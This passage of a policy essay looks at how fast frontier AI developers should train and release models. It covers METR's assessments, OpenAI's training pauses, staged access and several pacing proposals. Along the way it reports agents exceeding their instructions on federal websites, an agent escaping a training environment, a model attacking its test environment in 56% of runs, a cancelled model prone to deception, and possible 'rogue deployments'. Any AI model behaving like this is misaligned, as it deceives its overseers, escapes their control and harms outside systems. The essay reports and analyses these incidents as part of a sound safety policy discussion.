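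Anthropic has given METR unusually deep access, and METR's reviews show how much such access can correct a developer's own assessment. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described exceeding two as seemingly plausible. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's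 early-warning threshold.

METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the old rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Staff had said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The difference between that figure and METR's estimate is a good reason not to rely on what staff say about their own use.

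Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions and to say where the removals mattered. When a British House of Commons committee later asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR but would not give the committee the missing material. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

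Anthropic's reason is serious because a public account of how to speed up AI research could shorten everyone's release intervals. It also means that outsiders are least likely to see the evidence for the internal lessons that matter most to the pace of AI. Five days after METR published, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

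Evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made staff less willing. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in October the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

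The public record does not show who is right, because the communications in question are confidential. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because other employees have to guess what is allowed. Someone who notices something odd in a test, as the team did in May, may decide it is safer to say nothing.

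### Keeping the strongest models inside

These arrangements will matter more if developers stop releasing their best models. In the November 2026 Axios report, Mills wrote that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. He wrote that these models had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

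Keeping a model internal reduces one danger, because criminals can't rent it. The attackers whom Britain's cyber agency described in November were using whatever models they could get. But the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was already internal-only. Months earlier, METR had studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

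The release gap would also widen quickly. Anthropic says the length of task that AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend. If a developer withheld its new models for eight months, its staff would have models that could complete tasks four times as long as the public's models could. On the earlier trend, the tasks would be a little over twice as long. Customers would have eight more months to learn to use the model they had, so the adoption gap might narrow, but what they learned would apply less and less to the models the developer was by then using to help build the next ones.

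A later release would then be a large step, and Trager and Mowshowitz expect lessons from earlier models to fail when the step is large. Hammond suspects that developers will keep new models "private by default" if development keeps accelerating, in which case that release might never happen. Outside evaluators would be the only people beyond the company with direct experience of the strongest models. Under Transluce's present terms, their findings would go only to a committee of OpenAI's board.

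## What the gap implies for the pace of releases

Companies and governments could respond to the two gaps in at least five ways. They could get people to adopt models faster, train new models more slowly, hold back releases, release models in stages, or make each step wait for evidence from the last. Some of these responses narrow one gap by widening the other.

### How each response moves the two gaps

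Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's strongest model can complete 32-hour tasks, its strongest released model 16-hour tasks, and a typical firm trusts AI with one-hour tasks. Counted in doublings of task length, the release gap is one (from 16 hours to 32) and the adoption gap is four (from one hour to 16). Suppose also that the developer doubles its models' task length every four months, the rate Anthropic reports, and that firms double the length of the tasks they hand over every eight months. The table shows the gaps eight months later, in doublings.

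| Response | Release gap | Adoption gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Firms adopt twice as fast | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| The developer trains at half speed | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| The developer trains as before but releases nothing | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The developer releases only to a first group | 1 for the group, 3 for others | 5 for the group, 3 for others | 6 |
| The developer neither trains nor releases until firms' tasks have doubled in length | 1 | 3 | 4 |

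The release gap and the adoption gap add up to the distance between what the developer has built and what firms use. Holding back releases does not change this total, which depends only on training and adoption. It shifts two doublings from the adoption gap to the release gap.

Holding back releases therefore makes sense if the main danger comes from customers and criminals, but not if it comes from use inside the company. Slowing training helps in both cases but delays every benefit of the next model, including the ones customers are ready for.

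The example simplifies a good deal. Firms might adopt more slowly if no new model came out to interest them. Task length also does not show which tasks firms hand over to AI, and this matters because using AI for twice as much email would not help anyone find the double payments.

### Training pauses and cancelled releases

OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced that after several days of testing it could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing work on one of its own models for this reason (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). OpenAI had also paused some research after the Hugging Face incident. On 18 August, it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning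 on the latest models it meant to release, and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI used the time to repair faults that the incident had exposed. Engineers isolated the computers that run model-written code, removed shared services that an agent might exploit, and extended monitoring. Under a new rule, if the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

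The company also built a test from the incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation that the agents had been taking, and checked whether the models attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

This is a complete learning loop, and it did not involve customers' adoption. It was also easy to decide when to end the pause, because OpenAI knew which faults it was repairing and could check the repairs. A pause meant to discover unknown faults would have no such clear end point. The pause also gave customers no extra time, since Astra came out on 3 September, eight weeks after GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's average gap between releases is ten weeks.

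OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, agents took information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had already made public and posted it elsewhere online. Constantin attributes the pause to a different incident, in which an agent escaped from a training environment, and quotes OpenAI as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

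Three days later, news broke that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). People had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and deception and overreach do more damage when a model works alone.

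In this case, OpenAI learned of the failure from tests before deployment, without anyone outside the company having to suffer it. The next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models in Gray Swan's comparison. That fits the idea that OpenAI learned from the cancelled model, although one comparison cannot show what caused the improvement. Jackson credits the company for the decision to cancel but objects that a private company made it. A company under more commercial pressure could see the same test results and release the model anyway.

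Anthropic has slowed training and held back releases. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the first stage of training has been delayed by at least six weeks, and the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Some launches have slipped as a result. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others.

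A six-week delay is about a third of the time task length takes to double at Anthropic's stated rate. If everything afterwards slipped by the same amount, the company's models would at any given date handle tasks about a fifth shorter than they otherwise would have. That reduction is small compared with an adoption gap of several doublings. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" compared with the lead that American companies have over one another, which is rarely more than a few months.

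That competition had led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion earlier in the year. Its safety policy had committed it to pausing if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that the company dropped this commitment in February, arguing that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. By November it was delaying training on its own and asking Congress to make other developers slow down too.

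### Giving a few people access first

Developers have let selected people use a model's most dangerous abilities, an option between full release and no release. Anthropic withheld its first Claude Mythos models, which were unusually good at hacking, from general release. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as the first public Mythos-class model. Axios calls it a safer version of Mythos, and an Anthropic product manager said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it.

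OpenAI released Astra to everybody but limited its use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and then to defenders admitted through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For other users, the model refused 91.5% of requests in a test built from attempts to get round its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Releasing a model first to screened experts suits hacking capabilities, because the people most likely to cause harm are not the ones a developer wants to learn from. Defenders get a head start, and the developer can watch a small number of users closely. But screened experts are even less typical than ordinary early adopters, so the developer learns little from them about how a clerk will use the model.

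The safeguards may also reduce the kind of use that developers most need to observe. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. A person using ChatGPT can review the action and continue, but a task that reaches Astra through the API stops. A firm whose invoice-paying agent keeps stopping will probably return to an older model or to paying by hand. In that case, the cautious release lowers the risk from each use but leaves developers fewer long runs to learn from.

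### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

Amodei's argument for slowing depends on what people can learn during the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Present models do cheat, deceive and break into systems, so Amodei regards them as an almost endless source of insight. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to improve alignment.

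Iterative deployment rests on the same principle but differs in who does the studying. Amodei is thinking mainly of researchers examining models that already misbehave, and they can do that whether or not businesses have adopted the models. Wider use matters to his argument only indirectly, because he adds that society needs time to deliberate about how to use the technology.

His reasoning also does not show when waiting will stop being useful. If the models of 2023 were too simple for anyone to learn from them about those of 2026, somebody could say the same of today's models and those of 2029. Amodei would presumably answer that today's models already show the relevant kinds of misbehaviour in a mild form. Yudkowsky's objection to that answer is that a system able to win will behave differently from one that is not.

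Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, largely because AI now helps build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which he took as a warning about the whole industry. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

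He proposes three steps, which companies and governments could take in parallel:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded outside evaluators access like that of an employee, so that others can verify its promises. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
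3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify that the other side is complying.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for an American law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, explains them one by one:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or began using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
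- **Testing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The voluntary commitment would become a duty for all frontier companies.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company might have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one.
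- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Most of these rules apply before a model reaches customers, a stage that release delays do not affect. A regulator that could block only releases would leave the developer free to widen the release gap. Under Amodei's testing rule, the regulator could also stop internal use.

The prospects for such a law are uncertain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Stanton quotes one policy scholar who expects them to be more active in regulating AI and another who expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree that takes a whole day to say hello. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum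 that states can exceed.

### Rules that put the public ahead of the laboratory

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has worked out in more detail how a government might enforce a slower pace. Its *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options, which the group calls tentative, in response to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked for the tools to pace automated AI development.

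The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving any model, including internal ones. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

A milder version would reserve perhaps 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving about 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would have no reason to disguise capability work as safety work, because competitors could use the published results. It might also narrow the adoption gap a little, since companies with so much capacity to sell would have reason to lower prices and help customers use it. Firms would still have to clean their data and retrain their staff.

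The extra time under the 70% rule is supposed to help developers learn from deployment, but the rule could also weaken that learning. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to train on customer data or other records of external use. A developer that learned of the double payments could still write its own practice invoices and add a test, but it could not train the next model on the conversations in which the failure occurred.

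The third option would limit which models a company may use for AI research. The group's best guess is that the rule should require a model to have finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies would then have no reason to reserve a new model for research, and the public would probably have it before it could be used that way. The AI Futures Project calls this a "negative internal-public gap" and thinks it would help society respond. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its goals.

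Nine months is about twenty times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait, and at OpenAI's recent pace the public would receive about four flagship models in that time. The delay would be long enough for some real experience to accumulate. In the earlier example with two thousand firms, the feedback lag for double payments was about six months, so developers would have learned of the flaw and fixed it before the model began to help with research. With twenty firms the lag was 12 months, so the model would have begun to help with research before developers learned of the flaw.

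The group points out that this rule is most burdensome if AI research is about to accelerate sharply. People who doubt this have less reason to object to the rule, because if they are right, old models would do nearly as well. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, which the group thinks they could do after some practice.

Its preferred option, if governments could carry it out well, is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the danger of its future operations, and the government might require that danger to stay below, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42. The group gives a total of around 40% as its example of what the United States could achieve alone, down from 75% at full speed. These figures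 are illustrative judgements, and they reflect how little safety the group thinks unilateral pacing would add on its more pessimistic assumptions.

Unlike a fixed delay, a ceiling on risk would let a company go faster when it had good evidence of safety and would make it stop using a misaligned model. But it depends on assessors who can resist pressure from companies and on a government that will not use the system to punish a company it dislikes. Assessors would also have to estimate risk before failures happen, because a single failure may be irreversible. Customers' experience would therefore be one input among several.

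### Shared limits on capability

OpenAI published its own proposal on the day that Amodei published his principles. Under the proposal, limits on superintelligence relative to people could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Its central commitment is that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Altman had asked the UN Security Council for shared standards in September, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for common measurements and common rules for reporting incidents.

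The proposed yardstick, perplexity, has an exact definition. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's scores. He warns in Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* that AI-driven research could bring rapid advances in model training as early as 2027.

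A company can compute perplexity for an internal model on the day training ends, so a limit based on it could apply before the release gap opened. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it much better at predicting text, and the failures in long-running use came from persistence and access. Perplexity also doesn't measure exposure, since a model's score is the same whether ten people have used it or ten million. Constantin notes that the proposal also doesn't specify a consequence for breaking the limits.

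### Objections to pacing

Delaying the next model leads to deaths and financial losses if it would have cured diseases or prevented attacks. Amodei feels this himself, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges a smaller harm of this kind, which is that its restrictions will prevent some agencies and businesses from using Astra to repair their own weaknesses.

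The adoption gap weakens this objection for most customers. A firm that uses only a fraction of what its current model can do loses little if the next one arrives three months late. The objection is stronger for the few who already use models to their limit, including researchers and security teams. Giving them access first partly addresses the objection, but it leaves a company to choose who they are.

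Competition with China has influenced the American government more than any other objection to slowing down. Condon reports that Trump agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot. Amodei agrees that democracies must keep their lead, and would combine a slower pace with chip export controls, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and better protection of model files. In his second essay, he also welcomes a new hotline with China for reporting incidents.

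The AI Futures Project argues that a slower pace in the United States would also slow China. Chinese companies learn partly by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, and they may also steal algorithms or model files. If American companies had weaker models, there would be less to copy. How much this helps depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models, and the group does not treat it as a complete answer. The group would raise the ceiling on risk if China sped up and lower it if China adopted similar rules.

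Antitrust law is a narrower obstacle. Competitors who agree to delay their products may be violating it, whatever their motive. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued in September over the companies' public support for slowing down. Amodei had already accepted that some kinds of coordination would need government help. The problem largely disappears if a law sets the pace, because the companies then do not need to agree with each other. It also does not arise when a company delays on its own, as Anthropic did. The agreement on limits that OpenAI hopes laboratories will reach carries more legal risk, at least until a government adopts the limits.

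Open-weight models limit what developers can achieve by holding back releases. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. If that lag holds, withholding a dangerous ability for three months after a rival has released it gains almost nothing, because by then anyone can download a model of similar strength. A staged preview gives defenders a head start of about three months, which is too short for a hospital that needs a year to change its systems.

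However, the figure is measured from the best public models. If open-weight developers depend on distilling those models, holding back the leaders' releases would slow open-weight developers too. The objection also does not apply to limits on training or internal use when the danger comes from agents inside a company, since a downloadable model elsewhere does not make those agents safer.

### What each view favours, and how much use is enough

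People who think we learn about AI from its use have most reason to favour faster adoption, with staged access to the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI has favoured both, and since August it has also paused training at times. The pauses fit its theory of learning from deployment less well, because they respond to failures inside the company that no customer could have reported.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen institutions than hold back models, because they expect restrictions on access to gain little time. Their view supports frequent small releases, which let people build defences against mild versions of each problem. It would support slower training only after evidence of the kinds Narayanan named, such as signs that attackers are gaining on defenders.

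People who think that capability is growing faster than experience with it have most reason to slow training and internal use. In Cotra's scenario the danger grows inside the company, so holding back a release would only make it harder to see. The nine-month rule fits this view well because it gives the public the first experience of each model. Narayanan might also accept it for that reason, and because it would do little harm if he is right about the speed of progress, but it would not satisfy Yudkowsky.

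None of these proposals specifies how much use is enough. Amodei's waiting period is measured in days, the AI Futures Project's rules are based on months and shares of computing power, and OpenAI's thresholds are based on capability. Reserving 70% of computing power for customers would guarantee a large amount of use, but customers could use all of it for routine tasks such as email.

The invoice example shows that the length of a wait between releases doesn't by itself determine how much evidence accumulates. Twenty firms that each receive 25 corrected invoices a month process about 230 in 14 days. If none of these led to a double payment, the rule of three would support a failure rate below about 1.3%. Nine months without a double payment would cover 4,500 invoices and support a rate below one in 1,500, which is enough to reveal a flaw that occurs once in a thousand invoices. But if the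 firms spent six of those months connecting the model to their systems, they would process only 1,500 invoices, and the limit would rise to one in 500.

A rule could specify how much supervised use is required before a release. For instance, before a developer offered a model that pays invoices without supervision, a regulator might require 3,000 corrected invoices from its predecessor's supervised use, spread over enough firms that no single supplier dominated the record. Someone would have to choose the acceptable failure rate, and the developer would need its customers to count errors such as double payments.
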